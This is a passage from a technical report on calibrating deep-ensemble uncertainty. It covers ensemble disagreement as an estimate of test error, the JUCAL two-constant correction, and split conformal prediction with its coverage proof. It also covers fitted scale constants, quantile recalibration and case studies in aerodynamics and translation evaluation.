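Rahaman and Thiery reached the same conclusion in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2021). On the full CIFAR-100 training set, single networks had a calibration error of 9.8 percent, and averaging their predictions reduced it to 5.9 percent. Temperature scaling reduced the single networks' error to 2.1 percent, but averaging the predictions of these scaled networks raised it to 13.2 percent. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature gave an error of 3.4 percent.

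Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 78.4 percent in that experiment. If the corrected networks' average confidence matched their accuracy, this rise accounts for 7.6 of the 13.2 points, and the confidence lost to disagreement accounts for the other 5.6.

Most of their experiments used 30 networks and very small training sets, such as 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They also used mixup, a common technique that trains networks on blends of two images and their labels and tends to make them underconfident. Averaging the predictions of such networks increases the underconfidence. On test images with added noise, single networks had a calibration error of 6.6 percent, and their ensemble had an error of 15.1 percent. Correcting the averaged predictions reduced the error to 1.7 percent.

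An ensemble can be underconfident on average but overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Rahaman and Thiery sorted test images by their distance from the nearest training image, using a separately learned measure of similarity. The ensemble's entropy rose with distance, as it should, but not by enough, because accuracy fell faster than confidence.

### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Disagreement between classifiers can also be measured by how often two networks choose different classes. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data with different seeds and compared their predictions on unlabelled images. The fraction of images on which two networks disagreed was close to their test error. This is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 30 percent of images could disagree on anywhere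 from 0 to 60 percent of them. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported a similar match in 2020, but for networks trained on separate datasets.

The table gives averages over 100 networks of one design, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
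| Training data and initialisation | 33.6% | 34.8% |

When the networks were trained on the same data, their disagreement rate was about a tenth too low, as one would expect if shared examples lead to some shared errors. The rate was still far closer to the error than the spread was in most of the regression studies.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Take two classes and consider all inputs for which a fraction $q$ of possible training runs choose the first class. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability

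$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

Suppose the first class is correct for a fraction $q$ of these inputs. A random run is wrong when it chooses the second class and the first is correct, or the reverse. The probability of this is again $2q(1-q)$. The true label behaves like the prediction of one more network, so this is the classification version of the case where the true value is exchangeable with the members' predictions.

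Disagreement estimates the error rate of a single network, not that of the ensemble. At $q = 0.7$, two runs disagree 42 percent of the time and each is wrong 42 percent of the time, but the majority choice is wrong only 30 percent of the time. Disagreement also matches error only when averaged over the whole dataset. On many individual images, disagreement was larger or smaller than the error, and these differences cancelled out in the average.

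Target noise can violate the condition. If 70 percent of identical inputs belong to one class and every network learns that proportion exactly, the networks all choose that class and are wrong 30 percent of the time without ever disagreeing. The proportion of networks choosing each class is then miscalibrated, even though the networks' probabilities are calibrated.

Jiang and colleagues prove that when an ensemble is imperfectly calibrated, the gap between error and disagreement is at most the calibration error summed over all classes. For networks that differed only in initialisation, this limit was 9.8 points and the actual gap was 3.0. Disagreement also gave good estimates of error for most single pairs of networks. The theory doesn't explain why, since an ensemble of two had a calibration error of 45 points by the same measure.

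The main objection, from *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022), is that checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resembles the training data.

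Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration stays constant, using 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and evaluated on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds images of the same classes from another source. On both datasets, calibration worsened as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weakest on data where the networks disagree most. However, the actual gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error kept rising almost linearly with disagreement, so the empirical pattern is more robust than the theory offered to explain it.

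Kirsch and Gal also show that the result doesn't require an ensemble. The expected disagreement rate at an input is $1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2$, where $\bar p_k$ is the proportion of runs that choose class $k$. This is the error rate that the probabilities imply for a predicted class drawn at random from them, so one calibrated network could supply the same kind of estimate. They therefore regard the rate as a measure of total uncertainty rather than model uncertainty.

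The disagreement rate is most useful for checking a network on unlabelled data when those data are similar to the training data. Jiang and colleagues also tested it across photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For pretrained networks, the disagreement rate was similar to the error for most combinations of training and test style, but not when networks were trained on photographs and tested on sketches, or the reverse.

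### Correcting the two parts separately

A single temperature fitted to the averaged prediction treats two inputs with the same average probabilities identically, even if the members agree on one and disagree on the other. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, add a second constant, much as CLEAR does for regression. If $a_m(x)$ is member $m$'s vector of logits and $\bar a(x)$ is the members' average, the corrected prediction is

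$$\bar p(x) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar a(x)+c_2\bigl(a_m(x)-\bar a(x)\bigr)}{c_1}\right),$$

where softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. The constant $c_1$ is a temperature for the members, and $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the differences between them. The method tries a grid of values and keeps the pair with the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled validation data.

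Two inputs can have the same average probability of 0.7 when both members give 0.7 on the first but give 0.9 and 0.5 on the second. Setting $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$ leaves the first prediction unchanged, but it changes the members' probabilities on the second to 0.96 and 0.25, which lowers their average to 0.61. The correction can therefore change which inputs rank as most uncertain, which a single temperature can't do in a two-class problem.

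Working with logits also helps far from the training data, where logits often grow large. Suppose two members have logits of 2 and 4 in a two-class problem, and both logits double as the input moves away from the training data. The difference between the logits doubles, but both probabilities move towards 1, and the disagreement falls from 0.022 to 0.006 nats. A larger $c_2$ can counteract this.

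Heiss and colleagues tested the method on ensembles of language models fine-tuned to classify text. The models were small by current standards, with at most 770 million parameters. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on six datasets, with the models fine-tuned on each full training set.

| Dataset | 5 members, one temperature | 5 members, JUCAL | 50 members, one temperature | 50 members, JUCAL |
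|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| News | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| SST-2 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| SetFit | 0.543 | 0.497 | 0.531 | 0.497 |
| Tweet | 0.501 | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.468 |
| IMDB | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.098 |

With 50 members, the second constant improved the score by 2 to 13 percent. On four of the six datasets, a five-member ensemble with JUCAL scored better than a 50-member ensemble with one temperature. But when the models had only a tenth of the training data, JUCAL made no difference to the 50-member ensembles on Tweet and IMDB.

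JUCAL also improved the ranking of inputs on one test, which averages accuracy over all the cutoffs of a sparsification plot. On SetFit, the 50-member ensemble scored 90.2 percent both without correction and with a single temperature, and 92.4 percent with JUCAL. So the raw balance between the members' entropy and their disagreement was wrong in a way that no overall rescaling could correct.

Correcting each member before averaging gave poor calibration errors in the earlier studies. In the comparison with JUCAL, it was again among the worst on calibration error but came second to JUCAL on every other metric. Wibbeke and colleagues found the same kind of conflict between metrics in regression.

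Some evidence suggests that the two corrected parts measure different things. With more training data, the disagreement part fell on all six datasets for the 50-member ensembles, while the members' average entropy showed no consistent trend. That fits the usual interpretation that more data can reduce a model's uncertainty but not target noise. The method needs labeled examples, though, and these validation sets held between 5,000 and 112,000 of them. Heiss and colleagues note that their calibration sets were rather large.

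### Using disagreement to find errors

Some systems use disagreement to decide which cases a person should check. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon disagreement of five networks as its main score for deciding when to withhold automatic triage. Total entropy is the sum of this disagreement and the average entropy of the individual networks, so leaving out the average entropy needs a justification.

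In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (November 2026), Bernardino and Aparicio compared the two scores for this purpose. They were motivated by fake-video detection, where reviewers can watch only a small share of the clips. They used simulated detectors rather than real ones, and modeled each detector's logit as the sum of a signal for the correct class, an error shared by all detectors, and an error specific to that detector. In 40 percent of cases, on average, the detector-specific errors came from a different distribution that was up to six times as wide.

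The simulation included 200 studies for each of 40 combinations of ensemble size and width. Reviewers saw the 10 percent of cases with the highest score. Disagreement alone caught fewer of the ensemble's errors than total entropy in all 40 combinations, by 13 to 65 percentage points. When the detectors' errors were six times as wide in the unusual cases, the gap grew from 13 points with three detectors to 57 with fifty.

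If two members both give a class a probability of 0.5, they don't disagree, so a system that ranks cases by disagreement puts this one last, even though their average implies a 50 percent chance of error. A case where the members give 0.99 and 0.75 ranks higher, although their average implies only a 13 percent chance of error. Adding members makes the problem worse because averaging removes their individual errors from the ensemble's prediction but leaves the error they share, which disagreement doesn't measure.

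Bernardino and Aparicio prove a limit on what disagreement can add. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the common error, and let $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ be those of the individual errors in ordinary and unusual cases. Once the average logit is known, learning how widely the members' logits scatter changes the probability of error by at most

$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2-\tau_0^2)}{M s^2}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, $\tau_0 = 0.3$ and $\tau_1 = 0.9$, this is 6.6 percentage points for ten members and 1.3 for fifty. More members make it easier to recognise an unusual case, but an unusual case is then weaker evidence that the ensemble is wrong. The proof applies to ensembles that average logits, while the simulated ensembles averaged probabilities. In the simulations, even a score that combined the average logit with the scatter, using the true parameters, caught at most 3.7 percentage points more errors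 than entropy.

These results depend on the assumption of a common error and independent individual errors. The size of the deficit also depends on the parameters, and it was between 12 and 21 points when the common and individual errors were larger.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a vision-language model on medical questions about real chest X-rays and also found that disagreement need not help. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the entropy of a single model's output was higher for the wrong answer 86 percent of the time. For an ensemble with a disagreement of 0.057 nats, the figure was 75 percent. With errors limited to 5 percent of accepted answers, the single model could answer 88.5 percent of the questions and the ensemble 23.8 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement, because the ensemble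 and the single model can make different errors.

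## How conformal prediction rescales the spread

A spread with the wrong scale can still be useful if the user has labelled examples to measure the mismatch. Split conformal prediction uses these examples to calculate a single number that multiplies every new spread, so that the intervals reach the nominal level. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) traces both the method and the practice of dividing errors by a local scale to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

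### The algorithm

Start with a trained ensemble and a calibration set, which consists of n labelled examples that no member trained on. To get intervals with nominal level 1 − α:

1. For each calibration example, divide the absolute error of the ensemble mean by the spread. The result is the example's score, $r_i = |y_i-\bar f(x_i)|/s(x_i)$.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score with rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the conformal multiplier q.
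4. For each new input, report the interval $\bar f(x) \pm q\,s(x)$.

Suppose that 19 calibration examples have these scores, already sorted:

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3, 4.1, 7.5

For 90 percent intervals, α is 0.1 and the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest score is 4.1, so every new interval extends 4.1 spreads on each side of the prediction. The five networks in the opening example have an average prediction of 10.0 and a spread of 0.32. Their interval grows from 10.0 ± 0.52 to 10.0 ± 1.30, while the predictions stay the same.

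The calibration set can be too small for the requested level. With eight examples and α = 0.1, the rank is 9, but there are only eight scores. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calls a combination of n and α feasible only if the rank is at most n. The usual convention is to add an infinite score to the end of the list, which makes the interval infinitely wide in such cases. A finite interval needs at least 9 calibration examples at the 90 percent level, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent.

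### Why the coverage holds

Let $r_{n+1}$ be the score of a new example, which we can compute only once we know the true value. The true value lies inside the interval exactly when $r_{n+1} \le q$, so the proof must show that this inequality holds with probability at least 1 − α.

If the n calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, their scores are too, because the ensemble was fixed before anyone looked at the examples and the same function scores each one. If no two scores are equal, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

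If its rank is k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it can't exceed the kth smallest of them, which is q. If its rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so it exceeds q. Hence

$$P(r_{n+1}\le q) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

In the example, this probability is 18/20, or 90 percent. The n + 1 matters most for small calibration sets. With ten examples and a 90 percent target, the algorithm takes the tenth score, which gives 91 percent coverage. The ninth would give only 9/11, or 82 percent.

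Rounding up can raise the coverage above the nominal level, but by less than 1/(n + 1). Tied scores can raise it further. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) breaks ties at random in its proof and bounds the extra coverage by the size of the tied group divided by n + 1.

The guarantee does not depend on the distribution of the errors or on what the spread measures. It holds even if the members share a large error, the spread leaves out all the target noise, and there are only two networks. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, it holds even for a model that fits the data extremely poorly. Such a model produces large scores, which make the intervals wide.

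The argument depends on exchangeability, which fails if the new data come from a different source than the calibration set. Exchangeability also fails if the ensemble was trained on the calibration examples, because its errors on them would be smaller than on new data, and the new score would tend to rank too high.

Holding out a calibration set leaves fewer examples for training. Bagged ensembles can avoid this because each member is trained on only some of the examples, so the user can compute the error on each example using only the members that weren't trained on it. Dewolf and colleagues note that this method lacks a formal proof of validity, but they consider its validity plausible because these errors tend to be too large. A standard deep ensemble can't use this method because every member is trained on all the examples.

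The 90 percent coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the examples are independent and their scores continuous, the coverage from one set of 19 examples varies around 90 percent with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is just under 1 point.

### When one example contains many points

Many networks predict a whole curve or field, such as the temperature at every point of a grid. Neighbouring points in a simulation have similar errors, so a thousand points from one simulation don't count as a thousand exchangeable examples.

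Matlia, Moya and Lin (2026), in *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles*, deal with this for deep ensembles of networks that map one function to another. They use the score defined above, apart from a small constant in the denominator, and treat each input function with all its output points as a single unit. They assume that the units are exchangeable and allow any dependence between the points within a unit. Their guarantee concerns the average fraction of points covered in a new output function. With K calibration functions and many points on each, the lower bound is about

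$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{K}{K+1}.$$

For 100 functions, a nominal coverage of 90 percent gives a bound of 89 percent. For five, the number of simulations the crash study held out, the bound is only 75 percent, regardless of how many points each simulation has. The shortfall comes partly from how Matlia and colleagues compute the quantile, and they mention that other conventions can give stronger bounds.

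One such convention is conformal risk control, which Jaber, Vallot and colleagues (2026) apply to fast approximations of physical simulations in *Conformal risk control for model-form uncertainty in parametric non-intrusive reduced-order models*. To choose the multiplier, they count one imaginary extra simulation as missed at every point. With 200 calibration simulations and α = 0.1, the multiplier must be large enough that the intervals miss at most 9.55 percent of the calibration points on average, instead of 10 percent. The lower bound on average coverage for a new simulation is then the full 90 percent. With five calibration simulations, no finite multiplier would be enough, because the imaginary one alone would make up a sixth of the total, which is more than the 10 percent allowed.

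### The multiplier as a diagnosis

After correction, the intervals' coverage no longer shows whether the raw spread had the right scale. Jaber and colleagues point out that multiplying every spread by a constant c divides every score, and therefore the multiplier, by c, so the intervals don't change. The same cancellation happens in risk control, which they present as free of this limitation. In both methods, the multiplier contains the information about the original scale, so studies should report it.

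If errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation R times the spread at every input, the 90 percent multiplier approaches 1.645 R as the calibration set grows. For a calibrated spread (R = 1), the multiplier is about 1.64. In the earlier example with target noise and shared error, the error was 2.28 times the spread, so the multiplier would be about 3.75.

Both figures are for a spread equal to its true value $\sqrt v$ at every input. The spread of five networks varies by chance, so its multiplier comes from the t distribution, as before. The table uses the same four cases as the derivation, with five networks and a spread computed with M − 1 in the denominator.

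| Case | R | 90% multiplier, exact spread | 90% multiplier, spread of five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and shared error | 2.28 | 3.75 | 4.86 |
| Truth exchangeable with members | 1.10 | 1.80 | 2.34 |
| Error exactly equal to spread | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.13 |
| No noise, no shared error | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

An ideal ensemble of five networks would therefore need a multiplier of 2.3, so a multiplier of that size isn't evidence of shared error or missing noise, but one near 5 is. Kahle and Zipoli had to multiply the spread by 14 for aluminium and 7.7 for water to bound 90 percent of the force errors. These were in effect conformal multipliers, though without the n + 1 correction. If the errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian but the same R, the multiplier rises at high nominal levels such as 99 percent but can fall at 90 percent.

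Jaber and colleagues use the multiplier to compare two error bars for the same predictions. Their models describe each simulation result as a combination of a few basic patterns and predict the coefficients with Gaussian processes. The first error bar is the Gaussian processes' standard deviation, which leaves out the error from using too few patterns. The second is computed by varying the patterns as well.

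At the 90 percent level, conformal prediction multiplied the first error bar by 3.1 for a tyre-manufacturing process, 8.5 for a smooth test problem and 155 for a moving wave that three patterns describe badly. It multiplied the second by 1.1, 2.1 and 39, respectively. Jaber and colleagues take a multiplier of around 1 as the target. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the target at this level should be 1.64, so the 1.1 suggests that the second error bar was somewhat too wide for the tyre process.

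The multiplier measures only the error bar's scale, not how well it tracks the actual error. On the smooth problem, the error bar with a multiplier of 2.1 had almost no correlation with the actual error (0.03), while the one with a multiplier of 8.5 had a correlation of 0.76. The first still gave corrected intervals about half as wide as the second, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee narrow intervals.

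### Inputs where the members nearly agree

Dividing by the spread produces very large scores when the spread is close to zero. If the spread is 0.01 and the error is 1, the score is 100. A few such scores don't matter, because the 90 percent multiplier doesn't depend on how large the top tenth of scores are. If they make up more than a tenth of the calibration set, the multiplier becomes very large and the intervals at all other inputs become far too wide. At new inputs with a near-zero spread, the intervals are too narrow even with a large multiplier.

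The common remedy is to add a constant β to the spread, both in the score and in the interval:

$$r_i = \frac{|y_i-\bar f(x_i)|}{s(x_i)+\beta}, \qquad \bar f(x)\pm q\,\bigl(s(x)+\beta\bigr).$$

With β = 0.3, the score of 100 falls to 3.2. The score for an error of 1 at an input with a spread of 0.3 falls from 3.3 to 1.7. A very small β does little more than prevent division by zero. As β grows, differences in spread affect the intervals less, until all intervals have nearly the same width.

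*Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data* (November 2026) combines four tree-based models and sets β to the median spread, so β makes up half the denominator at a typical input. Normalisation does not suit every variable. *Uncertainty quantification via conformal prediction in data assimilation* (2026) uses a normalised method for wind and water height but not for rainfall, because rainfall is zero at many grid points and the scores would be unstable or inflated.

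The coverage proof still holds for any β that the user chooses without looking at the calibration examples. But the multiplier no longer directly measures how well calibrated the raw spread is. If the spread is 0.5 everywhere and β is also 0.5, the multiplier falls from 3.75 to 1.88, which makes an overconfident ensemble look nearly calibrated.

### Dividing by the spread, adding to it or ignoring it

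The guarantee holds for any score, so the user can choose another one. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this choice the most important decision in applying the method, because it determines how wide the interval is for each input.

The simplest score is the absolute error without any scaling. Its intervals have the same width everywhere and ignore the ensemble's disagreement. An additive score starts from an existing interval with limits l and u, such as the naive interval, and measures how far the true value lies outside it:

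$$r_i = \max\bigl(l(x_i)-y_i,\; y_i-u(x_i)\bigr).$$

The score is negative when the true value is inside the interval. The correction moves both limits outwards by the same amount q at every input, or inwards if q is negative. Romano and colleagues introduced this score in 2019 for networks that predict quantiles.

The five inputs in the table near the start of the report had spreads of 0.1 to 0.5 and errors of 1 to 5, each exactly ten times its spread. Five examples are too few for a conformal guarantee but enough to compare the corrections. Each correction is the smallest of its kind that covers all five true values. The last column repeats the calculation for errors of 3 at every input, whatever the spread.

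| Correction | Average half-width, errors ten times the spread | Average half-width, all errors equal to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the spread | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Add to the naive 90% interval | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Same width everywhere | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Multiplying the spread by a single factor works best when the spread ranks the errors correctly and only its scale is wrong. Adding a fixed amount helps little in that case, because the naive intervals are so narrow that the added amount is much larger than the differences between them. When the spread carries no information about the error, multiplication triples the average width, because the factor must be large enough to cover the errors where the spread is smallest, and the same factor applies to the larger spreads.

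*Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) warns that unscaled errors usually give overly wide bands for fields that are harder to predict in some places than in others. Dividing the errors by a scale narrows the bands if the scale follows the difficulty, but widens them on average if the scale varies only by chance. In the first row of the earlier table of multipliers, the true spread is 0.5 at every input, so the computed spread of five networks varies only by chance. Scaling by it gives intervals with an average half-width of 2.28, compared with 1.88 for constant-width intervals with the same coverage.

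### Fitting one or two constants

Many studies use a simpler repair. They assume that the error at each input is Gaussian with a standard deviation of a times the spread, and choose the constant a that gives the held-out errors the highest likelihood. This means minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\bigl(a\,s(x_i)\bigr)+\frac{\bigl(y_i-\bar f(x_i)\bigr)^2}{2a^2s(x_i)^2}\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

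$$a^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2.$$

The fitted constant is therefore the root mean square of the same scores that conformal prediction sorts. For the 19 scores listed above, a is 2.57, and the half-width of the 90 percent interval is 1.645 × 2.57 = 4.23 times the spread, close to the conformal multiplier of 4.1. But if the largest score were 20 instead of 7.5, the likelihood method would give a multiplier of 8.2, while the conformal multiplier would still be 4.1.

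A second constant can represent error that doesn't depend on the disagreement. Palmer, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models*, replace the spread s with a·s + b and fit both constants by likelihood. They compute the errors for this fit by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the training set and predicting the rest, so the final ensemble can still use every example.

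The tests mainly used ensembles of models other than neural networks, with each model trained on a random resample of the data. The table shows the standard deviation of the error divided by the spread, which should be 1. A value below 1 means the spread is too wide. The constant b is in units of the standard deviation of the training targets.

| Ensemble and dataset | Before correction | After correction | a | b |
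|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, synthetic data | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Random forest, diffusion of impurities in metals | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Random forest, stability of perovskites | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian processes, diffusion | 2.18 | 0.96 | 1.87 | 0.05 |
| Linear ridge regression, diffusion | 1.57 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 0.15 |

On the same diffusion data, the spread was too wide for random forests and less than half the required width for Gaussian processes, so a correction factor found for one kind of model can't be reused for another. The random forests' spread may have been too wide because they averaged the predictions of 500 trees, and the spread of individual trees overstates the error of such a large average.

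Palmer and colleagues also grouped the predictions by stated uncertainty and compared that uncertainty with the actual error in each group. After correction, uncertainty and error matched closely for random forests. For ridge regression, the error grew only 0.6 times as fast as the stated uncertainty, even though the overall scale was nearly right. Linear models err mostly through bias, which resampling the data doesn't reveal, and no choice of a and b can make the uncertainties rank predictions correctly by their likely error.

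In another experiment, they added noise to the synthetic data. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.5 times that of the original targets, a fell from 0.39 to 0.17 and b rose from 0.11 to 0.41, so the correction replaced the trees' disagreement with an almost constant allowance for noise. At a noise level of 0.3, the uncorrected spread had a ratio of 1.02 and would have passed a test of its overall scale, but the actual error grew only 0.28 times as fast as the spread. The trees disagreed too much, and the spread left out the noise. These two errors cancelled out on average, but the intervals were too narrow where the spread was small and too wide where it was large.

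The study's only neural-network test used 25 small networks on the diffusion data. The correction worked well wherever there were enough predictions to judge it, though Palmer and colleagues thought 25 networks were probably too few to give stable constants. The correction failed on test data unlike the training data.

### A deep ensemble that needed shrinking

In *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, Yang and Yee (2023) used deep ensembles, as defined in the 2017 paper, to predict six aerodynamic coefficients of a missile from five flow conditions, such as speed and angle of attack. Each member predicted a mean and a variance for each coefficient. Yang and Yee then fitted a separate constant for each coefficient on 980 held-out examples and applied it to the total standard deviation, which combines disagreement with predicted noise.

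| Members | Average fitted constant | Range over the six coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.55–1.06 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.26–0.47 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.13–0.27 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.20 |

Almost all the constants are below 1, so the raw error bars were too wide. With 16 members, they were too wide by a factor of about seven. This fits the derivation, which shows that the spread overstates the error of the average when there is no noise or shared error. The labels had no random noise because they came from a deterministic solver.

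Yang and Yee explain the trend with an identity that follows from Krogh and Vedelsby's. The ensemble's squared error is lower than its members' average by the squared spread, and its total variance is higher than their average by the same amount. If the members are calibrated on their own, the ensemble's variance therefore exceeds its squared error by twice the squared spread. Averaging makes such an ensemble underconfident, as it does with classifiers.

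The identity explains why the error bars were too wide but not why the constant fell almost sixfold. Going from 2 to 16 members less than doubles the expected squared spread, and Yang and Yee found little change in prediction error. The two networks in the smallest ensemble may sometimes have agreed by chance, producing very large scores that would have raised its constant. Larger ensembles are more likely to contain an occasional outlying network, which could have widened their spread.

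For the two-member ensemble, the fitted constants reduced the average gap between observed and nominal coverage from 7.6 to 3.4 percentage points. The ENCE, computed over groups of test examples with similar target values, fell only from 0.21 to 0.16, because one constant per output can't correct differences between groups.

Rescaling can also change decisions based on the uncertainties, even when it keeps their order. Yang and Yee used the 16-member ensemble to choose flow conditions for the next simulation by a rule that weighs a high predicted value against high uncertainty. Multiplying all the uncertainties by one constant changes their weight relative to the predicted value, and with the corrected uncertainties, the rule selected noticeably different values for one of the five inputs. They ran only the first step of the search, so the effect on its final result is unknown.

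### What the rank adds to a fitted constant

A likelihood fit gives the best Gaussian scale for the held-out errors. Turning that scale into a 90 percent interval requires assuming that the scores are Gaussian and that the fitted constant is exact.

If the scores are Gaussian but the user has only ten held-out examples, the fitted constant is sometimes too small, and the 90 percent intervals cover 87 percent of new values on average. Conformal prediction with the same ten examples covers 91 percent.

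More data removes this problem but not the assumption about the shape of the score distribution. For five members with Gaussian errors and a constant true spread, the scores follow a t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Even with unlimited held-out data, a single fitted constant gives 92 percent coverage at the 90 percent level and 98 percent at the 99 percent level. Conformal prediction uses a separate multiplier for each level, so it doesn't need to assume a shape.

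Conformal prediction doesn't provide a standard deviation or a probability density, so applications that need either one, such as the search rule in the missile study, still have a reason to fit constants.

### Recalibrating every quantile

Quantile recalibration, which Kuleshov and colleagues proposed in 2018, lies between the two approaches. It corrects a whole predicted distribution without assuming a shape for the errors. For each calibration example, the user computes the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the true one:

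$$Z_i = F(y_i\mid x_i).$$

If the forecast is calibrated, 90 percent of the $Z_i$ are at most 0.9. If only 80 percent are, recalibration relabels the forecast's 90 percent quantile as an 80 percent quantile. The new 90 percent quantile is the forecast's quantile at the level that 90 percent of the $Z_i$ do not exceed, which might be 0.98.

For the Gaussian forecast behind the naive interval, $Z_i$ increases with $(y_i-\bar f(x_i))/s(x_i)$, the conformal score before taking the absolute value. Sorting the $Z_i$ therefore sorts these signed scores, and each recalibrated quantile is the ensemble mean plus a fixed multiple of the spread. Because the scores keep their signs, the upper and lower limits get different multiples, which can partly correct an ensemble that predicts too high.

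*A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) proves that the connection is exact with one small change to the standard method. That method estimates the share of $Z_i$ below a given level by dividing the number below that level by n. Dividing by n + 1 instead turns it into conformal prediction of one-sided limits at every level at once, with $Z_i$ as the score. The standard version and smoothed versions lack the exact guarantee.

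They also compared the methods on 57 datasets, using single networks rather than ensembles. Corrections fitted after training, including quantile recalibration and the additive conformal score, gave significantly better calibration than penalties added to the training loss. However, one common version of recalibration, which interpolates linearly between the $Z_i$, clearly worsened the likelihood, while a smoother version did not worsen it much.

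Dheur and Ben Taieb attribute the good calibration to the conformal guarantee, but the versions of recalibration they tested don't have the exact guarantee. The more likely reason is that the errors are measured on held-out data. With about 7,500 examples, the size of their largest calibration sets, dividing by n + 1 instead of n changes a level by at most 0.01 percentage points. For the smallest dataset, with about 20 calibration examples, the change can reach almost 5 points.

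## Coverage measured before and after correction

Conformal prediction sets the coverage of the corrected interval in advance, so finding out how far the raw interval was from its nominal level requires measuring its coverage before correction. The result depends heavily on whether the raw interval uses only the spread of the ensemble's predictions or also includes predicted noise.

### Translation scores, with the spread alone

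Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested the naive interval on COMET, a model that reads a sentence, its machine translation and a human reference translation, and predicts the score a human judge would give the machine translation. The ensemble consisted of five copies trained with different seeds on human scores from the 2017 to 2019 rounds of a translation competition. The test data came from the 2020 round and covered 16 language pairs. The members did not estimate noise, so the raw 90 percent interval was the mean prediction plus or minus 1.64 times the ensemble's spread.

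The table compares this ensemble with four other error bars for the same task. The dropout method runs one network 100 times, each time switching off a random part of it, and uses the spread of the results. The error predictor is a second network trained to predict the first one's errors on held-out examples. Coverage is in percent, and the multiplier applies to the half-width of the raw interval.

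| Error bar | Raw coverage | After ordinary calibration | After conformal correction | Multiplier | Corrected width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, spread alone | 29.1 | 66.2 | 91.3 | 7.06 | 3.07 |
| Dropout, spread alone | 23.8 | 66.6 | 90.0 | 8.01 | 2.63 |
| Quantile regression | 78.7 | 69.0 | 90.5 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Single mean-variance network | 82.2 | 68.3 | 89.9 | 1.31 | 2.30 |
| Error predictor | 86.2 | 66.1 | 89.9 | 1.14 | 2.49 |

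The two methods that rely on disagreement missed more than 70 percent of the true scores. The three that learn the size of the errors from data missed between 14 and 21 percent.

The raw half-width is 1.64 spreads, so a multiplier of 7.06 extends the corrected interval 11.6 spreads to each side. An ideal ensemble of five would need 2.3 spreads, or 2.6 if the variance is computed by dividing by M instead of M − 1. The scale was therefore too small by a factor of four or five, even after allowing for the small number of members.

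The scale was not the only problem. If the errors were Gaussian and proportional to the true spread, a raw coverage of 29 percent would imply a corrected half-width of about 9 spreads. The actual half-width was larger, so either the errors had heavier tails or the spread tracked them poorly. Poor tracking would also explain why the ensemble needed the widest intervals after correction, a third wider than those of the single mean-variance network. The ensemble's slightly higher coverage accounts for only a few percent of that difference.

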